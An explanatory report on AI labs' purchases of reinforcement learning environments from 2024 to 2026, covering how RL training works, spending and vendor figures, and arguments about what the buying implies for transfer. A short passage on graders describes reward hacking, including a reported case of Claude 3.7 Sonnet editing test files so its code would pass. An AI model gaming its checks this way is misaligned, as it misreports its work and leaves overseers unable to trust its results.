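# What AI labs' bulk buying of reinforcement learning environments says about transfer, 2024–2026

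## What a reinforcement learning environment is, and what transfer means

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training software changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, makes its attempts inside an environment, which consists of the actions it can take and the files, websites or programs it acts on. An environment can be a folder of source code with a command line, a copy of a travel-booking site, or a working imitation of Excel. Since 2024 the leading AI labs have paid outside companies, or vendors, to build environments in large numbers. Observers disagree about what this buying implies about transfer, which is improvement on tasks of a kind the model did not train on.

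### One task, from prompt to weight update

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and environment companies for the research group Epoch AI. They give the example of an Excel clone in which the model must build a pivot table (a summary that groups rows and totals them) showing revenue by region. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar working system that runs on real Microsoft Excel and has 5,928 training tasks drawn from an online help forum.

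A task consists of a prompt and a grader. Here the prompt is an instruction to total revenue by region on a new sheet, and it comes with a workbook of raw sales records. In Chi and colleagues' system, the model can search for cells, read a range, fill in a formula, delete rows or run Python code, and it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A complete attempt, called a rollout, took about 20 turns early in training and about 11 by the end. When the model stops or reaches the step limit, the workbook in its current state is the answer.

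The model gets the same prompt many times, say 64, each time with a fresh copy of the workbook. The rollouts differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. One rollout gets the table right, another totals the wrong column, and another drops a region. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64 rollouts per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16.

The grader then opens each finished workbook, recalculates it, and compares the cells that matter with a reference workbook. Chi and colleagues score the workbook 1 if all of those cells match and 0 otherwise. The task's pass rate is the share of rollouts that succeed.

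The last step turns scores into a change of weights. Chi and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, which compares each rollout with the others on the same task. If rollout *i* scores *r<sub>i</sub>*, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group. The update makes every token in a rollout with a positive advantage somewhat more probable, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage less so, within a cap that keeps single steps small. No signal marks which action was the good one. Useful actions gain because, over many rollouts, they turn up more often in the successes than in the failures.

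With scores of 0 and 1 and a group of 64, the formula gives these values:

| Successes out of 64 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 48 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 64 | 0 | none to score |

A lone success is reinforced very strongly. But at a pass rate of 0% or 100%, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, despite using the computing time for 64 rollouts. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore discards any prompt whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. Adding that rule raised the system's score from 42% to 50% on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest.

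The same arithmetic explains a rule of thumb among buyers. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a true pass rate of 2%, the chance that all 64 rollouts fail is 0.98<sup>64</sup>, or about 27%. The chance is about 8% with 128 rollouts and 72% with 16, so most groups of 16 would be wasted. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) selects prompts on this basis, estimating each prompt's pass rate and favouring those whose groups are likely to contain both successes and failures.

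The big labs may not use GRPO. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, expect them to stay with private variants of PPO, an older method in which a second model predicts the score and training weights each rollout by how far its score differs from the prediction. This changes little here, because the second model soon learns to predict a score that never varies. Partial credit makes a bigger difference. Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *SheetAlign*, trained on the same Excel tasks but rewarded each rollout partly for the required cell edits it got right, so a nearly finished workbook outscores an untouched one even when both fail. All their training together added only 1.2 percentage points on SpreadsheetBench, a public test, after a better interface had added almost 16 without training.

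### Environments, tasks and what labs do with them

An environment is separate from the tasks it holds, although vendors usually sell them together. An Excel clone, once built, can hold hundreds of tasks, each needing only a new prompt, workbook and grader. *OSWorld* (2024), a test of computer use, defines 369 tasks on Ubuntu desktops with a browser, a mail program and an office suite. According to Barber and Denain, coding environments often hold just one task each, because it takes fairly little work to restore a code repository to its state before a given bug was fixed.

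People use the word "environment" too loosely for counts to be reliable. *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post by Prime Intellect, which hosts environments for public use, has more than 365,000 "environments" in its title, but its table lists the same items as tasks, in 23 collections. The documentation for Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub* uses the word for the control flow that determines how many agents work on a task and in what order. A thousand coding environments may be a thousand bug fixes, while one office clone may cover the work of several departments. Inferring anything from the number a lab has bought requires knowing which of these the seller was counting.

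Labs use the environments they buy for three main purposes: RL, benchmarking and supervised fine-tuning. RL is the largest, and an employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumber requests for benchmarks perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Benchmarking uses the same tasks and graders without updating the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab trains the model to imitate successful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a round of RL followed by fine-tuning on selected outputs. Fine-tuning can work from a single good attempt, while RL needs a group of attempts with different scores. One founder said that labs behind the frontier lean towards fine-tuning because large-scale RL is hard to run. Vendors often cannot tell which use a customer has in mind, so a sale is weak evidence even about the kind of training that follows it.

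All three uses depend on the grader. A model can sometimes score well by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. If the pivot-table grader checks only the values in certain cells, a model can type in the totals as plain numbers and never build a pivot table. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the test files so that its code would pass. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality in an environment.

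Graders also sometimes score work lower than it deserves. Prime Intellect describes coding tasks whose tests require a particular error message or internal function name, so a correct repair written differently scores zero. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project in which a model was learning to paint watercolours with code. Whenever the rendering software timed out, the attempt got the same score as a bad painting. Both kinds of error matter for transfer, because a model that learns a grader's quirks can improve its training score without learning anything useful for other tasks.

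### From mathematics to office work

Before this market existed, labs used RL to make chatbots agreeable and safe, with scores based on human preferences or written principles. The current practice began with o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes large-scale RL on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. On the 2024 AIME math exams, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

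Barber and Denain describe the training material as mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Such problems are appealing because grading them takes little effort and the results are hard to dispute. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), also from OpenAI, calls programming-contest problems "objectively gradable" and adds that o1 learned to write and run code in a secure environment. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a fuller account of its method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* describes checking final answers in mathematics by rule and running code against prepared test cases. The developers chose not to use a learned model to grade these problems because they had seen such graders lead to reward hacking.

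In OpenAI's announcement, o1 outperformed GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subject areas of MMLU, a broad academic exam, which looks like transfer well beyond math and code. However, human judges did not prefer o1-preview, the early release, on some natural-language tasks. OpenAI did not list the training tasks, so outsiders could not tell how much transfer contributed to either result.

The range of tasks then widened. By mid-2025 Patel and AJ were describing training on tool use and on operating a computer through its screen, and they expected labs to expand to hundreds of specialised domains. Some months later Barber and Denain, drawing on their interviews, named enterprise workflows as a major growth area. These are tasks such as filing an expense report, updating a customer record in Salesforce, or making slides from a brief. Checking this work usually takes more effort than checking a sum, and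 someone first has to build the software the model works in.

### Four distances of transfer

Suppose a lab trains a model on the pivot-table task and a few hundred others in the same Excel clone. The model might then improve at a new task in that environment, such as charting monthly costs or matching two lists of customers. This is the shortest distance for transfer, but even here it isn't guaranteed. The OpenEnv maintainers cite a calendar environment in which agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks gave explicit calendar identifiers and about 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. This comparison didn't measure the effect of training, but it shows how much a change of wording can affect performance in the same software.

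A farther form of transfer is using the same skill in different software. For example, a model that learned to summarise revenue in Excel might be asked to do it in Google Sheets, or in a reporting program with different menus and no cells. The idea of grouping and totalling carries over, but the clicks and formula names may not.

Transfer to a different occupation is even farther. A model trained on a financial analyst's work would have to get better at, for example, a personnel officer's, such as settling a dispute over leave or checking a job offer against company policy. Chi and colleagues partly test this. After training on general forum questions, their model went from 15.6% to 29.3% on beginner finance tasks and from 0.5% to 3.2% on human resources tasks, and stayed at 1.1% on real estate. These tasks come from different professions, but all of them are still in Excel, and the smaller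 groups contain very few tasks. The human resources gain amounts to about five more tasks solved out of 185.

The farthest form of transfer is on-the-job learning, where a model learns a new skill from instructions and experience while doing the work, without another training run. Suppose a firm uses its own inventory program, which no vendor has copied as a training environment. A new employee reads the manual, gets the first report wrong, learns from the correction, and needs no help by the tenth report. For a model to do the same, its earlier training must have improved its ability to learn, in addition to anything it taught about spreadsheets.

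*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that most research in this area tests agents on tasks and interfaces like those they trained on, so published results mostly concern transfer between similar environments. But developers often train general-purpose agents on a narrow set of environments and then deploy them across a far broader range, as *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study from Meta, points out.

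### What the purchases might reveal

The reach of an environment is how many kinds of work improve when a model trains on it, so broader transfer means larger reach. A lab's coverage is the share of the kinds of work it cares about that its training has improved. A lab that expects small reach must buy an environment for nearly every kind of work it wants covered. But a lab that expects varied practice to produce broad skill also has reason to buy many environments, so an outsider might not be able to tell from a lab's orders which it expects.

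The labs could clear this up by publishing what they train on and what each part of it improved, but they publish little. The *DAPO* team complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key technical details in the o1 post and the R1 report, and Barber and Denain list secrecy about training priorities among the reasons labs build some environments in-house. Outsiders can mostly see what kinds of environments the labs buy, how much they buy, and from whom. The question is how much outsiders can infer from these purchases about a lab's expectations of transfer at any of the four distances.

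## What the labs have spent and whom they pay

The most reliable figures on the labs' spending come from company accounts, but these cover computing and research as a whole. Figures for environments come from investors, analysts and people in the industry. The best known, more than a billion dollars in a year at Anthropic, is also the least reliable, because Anthropic's leaders discussed spending that amount but may never have done so.

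### Company accounts

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 have leaked. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives research and development costs of $7.81 billion for 2024, and TechSpot gives $19.18 billion for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, point out that $10.59 billion of the 2025 sum went to Microsoft, which rents computing to OpenAI. If all of that paid for computing, OpenAI can have spent at most about $8.6 billion of its 2025 research budget on data. This is a very loose upper limit, because the same $8.6 billion also had to cover salaries and other suppliers.

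Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. That would put 2025 spending at about $9.5 billion, which is close to the Microsoft payment in the leaked accounts, so the two sources roughly agree.

The main document for Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, which it filed on October 26. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports from the prospectus that computing is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, draws on the amended filing of November 2 and puts computing expense at $9.9 billion for the third quarter and $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, up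 from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. These figures include computing for serving customers as well as for training models.

Neither Forlini nor Sacra reports a line item for training data or environments, though the 318-page prospectus may have one. Computing spending is therefore the best available yardstick for Anthropic's environment spending.

### OpenAI's forecast for training data

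PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a leaked forecast that OpenAI would spend $500 million on acquiring training data "this year", and less in later years. "This year" could mean 2025 or 2026. The sum is 2.6% of OpenAI's total spending on research and development in 2025, and also 2.6% of its projected spending on research computing for 2026.

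Data's share of training costs may well shrink. The Decoder, also citing internal documents, reports that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training by the end of the decade. If data kept costing $500 million a year for five years, the total would be $2.5 billion, or about 0.6% of that spending.

Environments are presumably only part of the $500 million, because "training data" can also include answers written by experts, ratings of model output and licensed text. The figure is a forecast, and OpenAI has raised its other spending forecasts more than once.

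### Mercor's revenue

Labs' spending also appears in the accounts of the companies they pay. Mercor, which started in 2023 as an AI hiring tool, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write training material for labs and judge what models produce. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a July 2026 report by The Information on one of Mercor's financial documents. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that develop AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI.

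茄子 describes the $614 million as 70% more than a year earlier, and also as more than Mercor earned in all of 2025. Both can be true only if Mercor's sales fell in the second half of 2025, which seems unlikely for a company growing this fast. The 70% may instead be growth over the previous six months.

About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. On revenue of $614 million, that is around $410 million, which leaves about $200 million for Mercor. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, points out that the company's headline numbers are gross revenue. They measure what customers pay, so they are the right numbers for estimating lab spending, but they overstate Mercor's size relative to software companies. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

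Mercor also reported annualised revenue of $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Mercor's revenue in June was about $167 million, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. Mercor told investors it expected annualised revenue to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

On July 9 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a New York startup that builds environments. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had already personally invested in Deeptune, which Dina treats as a possible conflict of interest.

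In November Mercor announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. The investors included Nvidia and Salesforce. Vendors copy Salesforce's customer-records software, among other products, to make environments. Part of the money went to employees selling their shares, so less than $750 million is available for building environments. Mercor has not disclosed how much the employees received.

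Mercor's revenue comes from other products as well as environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a Mercor speaker describes environments as a recent addition to a wider "agentic data" business that began with material for training research agents. The revenue for the first half of 2026 also predates the Deeptune purchase. The published figures don't show what share came from environments, which could be a tenth or half.

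Mercor expects to depend less on the labs. It forecasts that AI startups and large companies will bring in more of its revenue than model developers by 2028, and that model developers will supply less than a third by 2030. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that companies will increasingly start from an open model and train it on their own work. If Foody is right, vendor revenue will become a poorer guide to lab spending each year. The labs' share of that revenue already depends on a few accounts. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

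### Estimates of environment spending

Some estimates cover spending on environments alone. The venture capital firm Wing published the most specific one for a single lab in January 2026. *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending "on the order of" tens of millions of dollars a year, under contracts it signed in 2025.

Wing's figure covers only payments to vendors that focus on coding and computer use. It leaves out expert data from companies such as Mercor, environments from vendors in other fields, the pay of Anthropic's own staff who build environments, and the computing needed to train on the data and environments. Wing doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure or list the vendors it had in mind.

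Wing's estimate is still plausible because it fits what others in the industry report. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. Twelve vendors at $1 million a quarter each would cost $48 million a year, which is within Wing's range. An investor in AI startups, though, has more reason to exaggerate this market than to play it down.

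Wing expected spending to grow three to five times into 2026. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million, spending would reach between $60 million and $450 million.

Wing calls Anthropic the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments. Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think OpenAI spends more than Anthropic on data overall. Both claims can be right, because OpenAI has many programmes that need data and buys from fewer vendors than Anthropic does.

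Kourabi and Patel give no dollar figure for Google. They describe its buying as decentralised, with researchers on separate teams choosing environments, mainly in coding, computer use and machine learning research. They think Google used relatively little computing for RL. They estimate that post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including RL, used less than 5% as much computing as pre-training. Google also has less need to buy copies of office software, because it owns Docs, Sheets and Slides and can see how people use them.

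### Prices and contracts

Interviews and market research give a reasonably consistent picture of prices.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with one vendor | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

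The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel, who report that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a browser. If it bought 300, they cost $6 million, about 0.03% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. OpenAI pays once for each site and can reuse it for later models. Overseas developers do much of the copying, which helps explain the price.

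The other prices come from Barber and Denain's interviewees, several of whom independently gave the same price range for tasks. The $20,000 tasks involve unusually complex software engineering. One researcher at a newer lab had seen whole contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.

Tasks can easily cost more than the software they run in. Suppose a lab buys a copy of a website for $20,000 and 300 tasks to go with it. The tasks would cost $60,000 at $200 each, or $600,000 at $2,000 each. Much of that money pays experts. Kourabi and Patel describe labs hiring finance professionals, doctors and lawyers, usually for at least three months, to design tasks, write out expected solutions and specify how a grader should award points. A lab that wants more tasks for software it already has will mostly pay for these experts' time.

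Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a vendor of software engineering environments, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing per task during RL. If that is right, the purchase price is about 8% of the combined cost for a $200 task and 45% for a $2,000 task. The estimate deserves some caution because Mechanize sells expensive tasks and benefits if labs believe that cheap ones waste computing.

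Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A vendor would need to sell the same environment to four or five labs to earn as much without exclusivity. Kourabi and Patel found that most specialist vendors have only one to three customers, so an exclusive sale is usually the better deal for them. Exclusivity also makes it harder to estimate the number of environments from spending, because the same budget could buy one exclusive environment or four or five shared ones.

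### The billion dollars at Anthropic

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were teaching models to use Salesforce's customer records, Zendesk's customer support tools and Cerner's health records, and that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. AI News' *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025) repeats the spending claim in those terms. Dataconomy's summary calls this "a reported plan" to allocate the money, which is a stronger claim than the original.

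At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Even the lower number is about 20 times the 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub that DeepSeek used to train its V3.2 model. If the quoted prices are for non-exclusive tasks and Anthropic insisted on exclusivity, each task would cost $800 to $10,000, and $1 billion would buy between 100,000 and 1.25 million.

Most of the money could not plausibly go to copies of websites. At $20,000 each, $1 billion would buy 50,000 of them. Even at the Slack price, it would buy more than 3,300, which is probably more business software than any lab could use.

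Training on 5 million tasks would also cost $12 billion in computing at Mechanize's $2,400 per task, compared with the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on all computing in the first nine months of 2026. Training on 500,000 tasks would cost $1.2 billion, which is much more plausible. So if Anthropic did spend the billion, it probably bought tasks near the expensive end of the range, or trained only lightly on many of them.

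There are several reasons to doubt that Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on environments alone. Split among a dozen vendors, that would be about $21 million each per quarter, well above the contract sizes that Barber and Denain's informants described. Even the highest reading of Wing's forecast for 2026 is less than $500 million. Mercor, one of the largest data companies, would collect about $1.1 billion a year at its early 2026 pace, but that covers data of every kind for all its lab customers. And if OpenAI budgeted $500 million for training data while outspending Anthropic, the $1 billion figure for Anthropic makes no sense.

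The evidence fits better with payments of tens of millions of dollars to environment vendors in 2025 and perhaps a few hundred million in 2026. The number is still possible, since the discussions may have covered expert data and in-house work as well as purchased environments, and Anthropic's revenue grew much faster in 2026 than most people expected.

On any of these figures, environments cost much less than computing:

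| Spending | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million, the top of Wing's range for Anthropic | Anthropic's computing, January–September 2025 | 2.1% |
| $450 million, the same after fivefold growth | Anthropic's computing, January–September 2026 | 2.4% |
| $1 billion, the amount Anthropic discussed | Anthropic's computing, January–September 2026 | 5.3% |
| $500 million, OpenAI's forecast for all training data | OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | 2.6% |

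The Anthropic percentages are rough. They compare a full year of environment spending with nine months of computing, which overstates the share. But the computing total also includes the cost of serving customers, so the percentages understate environment spending relative to training. If only a third of the computing went on training and research, $1 billion would be about 16% of that third. That would be a substantial cost, though still far smaller than the cost of computing.

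Spending on computing will rise again the next year. Sacra reports that Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026. Another $1 billion for environments would be equal to about 1.4% of that.

### The companies that sell environments

Many of the biggest sellers started as data companies. They hired people to label images, compare chatbot answers or write model solutions, and they added environments when the labs began asking for them. Barber and Denain name Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing as examples. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire for it.

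Scale AI used to be among the largest of these companies, with revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then absorbed most of it, and other labs largely stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to learn what data they needed most. Scale lost contracts with Google and OpenAI, and it now builds environments too as it tries to recover.

Surge gained from Scale's decline. Dataconomy reports that Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and has a new internal unit for environments, while Kourabi and Patel put its annual revenue rate closer to $1 billion. On either figure, Scale and Surge together took in well over $2 billion in 2024, before Anthropic signed the environment contracts that Wing describes. The labs were therefore already spending heavily on human-made data, and some of their current spending on environments has probably replaced spending on older kinds of data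 work. Counting these companies' total revenue as the environment market would greatly overstate the change.

The specialists are much smaller. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments at the start of 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and only early funding. Their list includes Bespoke Labs, Fleet, Habitat, Preference Model, Veris and Mechanize, which concentrates on software engineering. A few have since raised much more money. In April 2026, Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, which sells copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel, had reached a valuation of $750 million. Prime Intellect raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to the investment firm Mayfield.

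These valuations measure what investors expect to earn, and they can rise a long way before labs spend any more. They still affect prices. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic deliberately supports many different vendors, often as a new company's first customer, so that competition lowers costs. An active market also attracts investors, whose money lets vendors charge less than their environments cost to make. Venture capital funds may therefore be paying part of the cost of Anthropic's training material, and that part would not appear in Anthropic's accounts.

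Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires vendors in most fields to build on specified software frameworks, and that it has set up a platform for managing them. Barber and Denain's interviewees found quality control harder than finding experts. One founder said that difficulty producing enough good tasks limited the company's revenue. Sales at such a company reflect how much it can supply, so the labs might have bought more if more had been available.

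There is also a market for private code, because a lab can turn the code's history of bug fixes into tasks that no model has seen on the public internet. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed startups specifically for their code. Little of this spending would appear in a count of environment sales, even though the code ends up in environments.

Chinese labs buy from some of the same companies. Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that purchased environments contributed a great deal to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Chinese venture investors are trying to set up domestic suppliers that would charge less than American ones. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers.

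### What the labs build themselves

The labs spend money on building environments themselves as well as on buying them from vendors. Jennifer Li, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the news site TechCrunch in 2025 that all the big labs were building environments in-house, but also looked to outside vendors because the work is so complex. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing".

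Labs hire experts directly partly to save money. Mercor's gross margin is 33%, so it keeps about $33 of every $100 a lab pays, after direct costs. A lab that hires the same experts itself can keep some of that, although it then has to recruit and supervise them. OpenAI is building its own team for this kind of data, according to Kourabi and Patel, and already runs an internal platform, called Feather, for contractors' work. Elon Musk's xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it launched. For tasks in AI research, the labs' own staff are also better qualified than almost anyone a vendor could hire.

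Cursor, which makes a code editor, can build tasks from how its customers use the editor. Other labs work with software companies. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, whose software biologists use to manage their research, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create environments or tasks, though the terms are private. The lab may pay little or nothing for the environment itself, since the software company gets an agent that works well with its product.

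In-house work on environments appears in a lab's accounts as salaries, contractor fees and computing, mixed with other research and development spending. Vendor revenue excludes this work, so the payments above understate what the labs put into environments by an unknown amount. Changes in vendor revenue are also hard to interpret. If a lab's orders from vendors fell by half next year, the lab might have found that its models now transfer skills more broadly, or it might have hired the people who used to do the work at Mercor.

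## The view that the spending shows labs expect narrow transfer

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known attempt to infer the labs' expectations from their purchases. (He is not the Patel who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis reports.) In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that labs would not pay for so many environments if they expected their models to generalise well or learn on the job. He is arguing against people who have high hopes for RL and also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. By AGI he means AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs.

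### Patel's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Labs pay to train models in particular skills, such as navigating a web browser, building financial models in Excel and making PowerPoint slides.
2. A model that generalised well, or that learned on the job as people do, would not need this practice.
3. A lab that only wanted to automate AI research would not need it either, because an AI researcher can do without a consultant's skill at making slides.
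4. Labs do not pay for training they expect to be useless.
5. Therefore, the labs expect their models to keep generalising poorly and learning poorly on the job.

Patel's argument depends on the unstated assumption that labs avoid useless spending. He supports his claim that a good learner could skip the practice by pointing out that people don't rehearse every program they might ever use before they start work.

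He also argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make the environments pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not close. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone at a lab believes. His clearest example is robotics. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is already good enough for a lot of useful work. But developers still have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

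Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and "we could easily train for that." Patel objects that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task. In his view, human workers are valuable because they can learn such a task when a colleague explains it.

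The example illustrates well what training in advance can't cover, but it is an odd one for an argument about spending, because hardly anyone would pay to train a model on this work. Even 100 tasks at $200 each, the lowest price Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, would cost $20,000 for a skill that one group of biologists could use. The labs instead buy practice in Excel and web browsers, which hundreds of millions of people use.

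### Millidge on expert-made data

Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* made a related argument in August 2025. Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Millidge thinks a large fraction of algorithmic progress comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls the term a bit of a misnomer, since it includes gains from data.

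Millidge compares Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Their architecture and training setup are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs much better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which includes vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to improve benchmark scores. He likens Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them from birth for one exam, and Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle. The prepared child does well even on questions they have never seen, so training does transfer in this comparison, but only to similar tasks.

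The labs' heavy use of paid experts and copied websites reminds Millidge of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI for which specialists spelled out their reasoning as rules. He takes the need for so much expert work as a sign that models lack "the critical core of learning" an AGI would have, and he now expects AGI slightly later than he did before. He describes the post as "theoretically just vibes".

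Millidge's inference is safer than Patel's because it concerns what models need and doesn't require knowing what executives believe. If a lab could get the same results without the experts, it would have a strong reason to stop paying them, so the payments are some evidence that current models need the experts' material. They are much weaker evidence about models a few years from now, so a slight change in forecast seems right.

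The way RL works strengthens this argument. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so earlier training has to raise its pass rate above zero. If practice on other skills reliably did that, labs would need few expert demonstrations for each new skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel argues that labs need expert examples in every field because RL requires some initial chance of success. He points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, draft realistic securities filings and write template market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

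These advertisements are better evidence of narrow transfer than the existence of an Excel clone. They still aren't conclusive, because demonstrations also help with skills a model already partly has. For example, raising a pass rate from 2% to 20% greatly reduces the number of wasted rollouts.

Millidge also proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same amount of computing, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's site in 2026, reports a small version of this experiment, using public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. This supports Millidge's general claim, but the experiment covered only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It left out expert-written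 data and environments, the kinds of data that matter for Patel's argument.

One of its results does bear on transfer. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on ordinary web pages. The test was mostly multiple-choice questions in web-style English, and the researchers suspect that the specialised text helped little with it. They expect the Pile to do better at larger scales because it contains much more text.

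### Two objections and Patel's replies

Some people who expect AGI within five years told Patel that RL only has to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A million copies of this "automated Ilya", named after OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, could then work out how to make AI learn efficiently from experience, they said. Patel compares this to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would find a learning algorithm that people have sought for most of a century.

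That reply is about whether the plan would work. It doesn't help show what labs expect, because a lab could believe in the plan and be wrong. Patel also replies that labs wouldn't spend money teaching models to make slides if their goal were to automate research. This does bear on what labs believe, but they can have more than one goal. Patel wrote in June 2026 that they have two, automating white-collar work and automating AI research. Slides serve the first, and revenue from office customers can help pay for the research.

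Patel had also become less dismissive of the plan by then. He said that whether AI systems could solve the remaining research problems without human-level learning was a question for a future essay, and he criticised people who completely rule out AI speeding up AI progress.

The other objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is much more efficient than having every copy of the model relearn it for each user. Patel largely accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he replies that most jobs also require a lot of company-specific knowledge, which models have no robust way to pick up.

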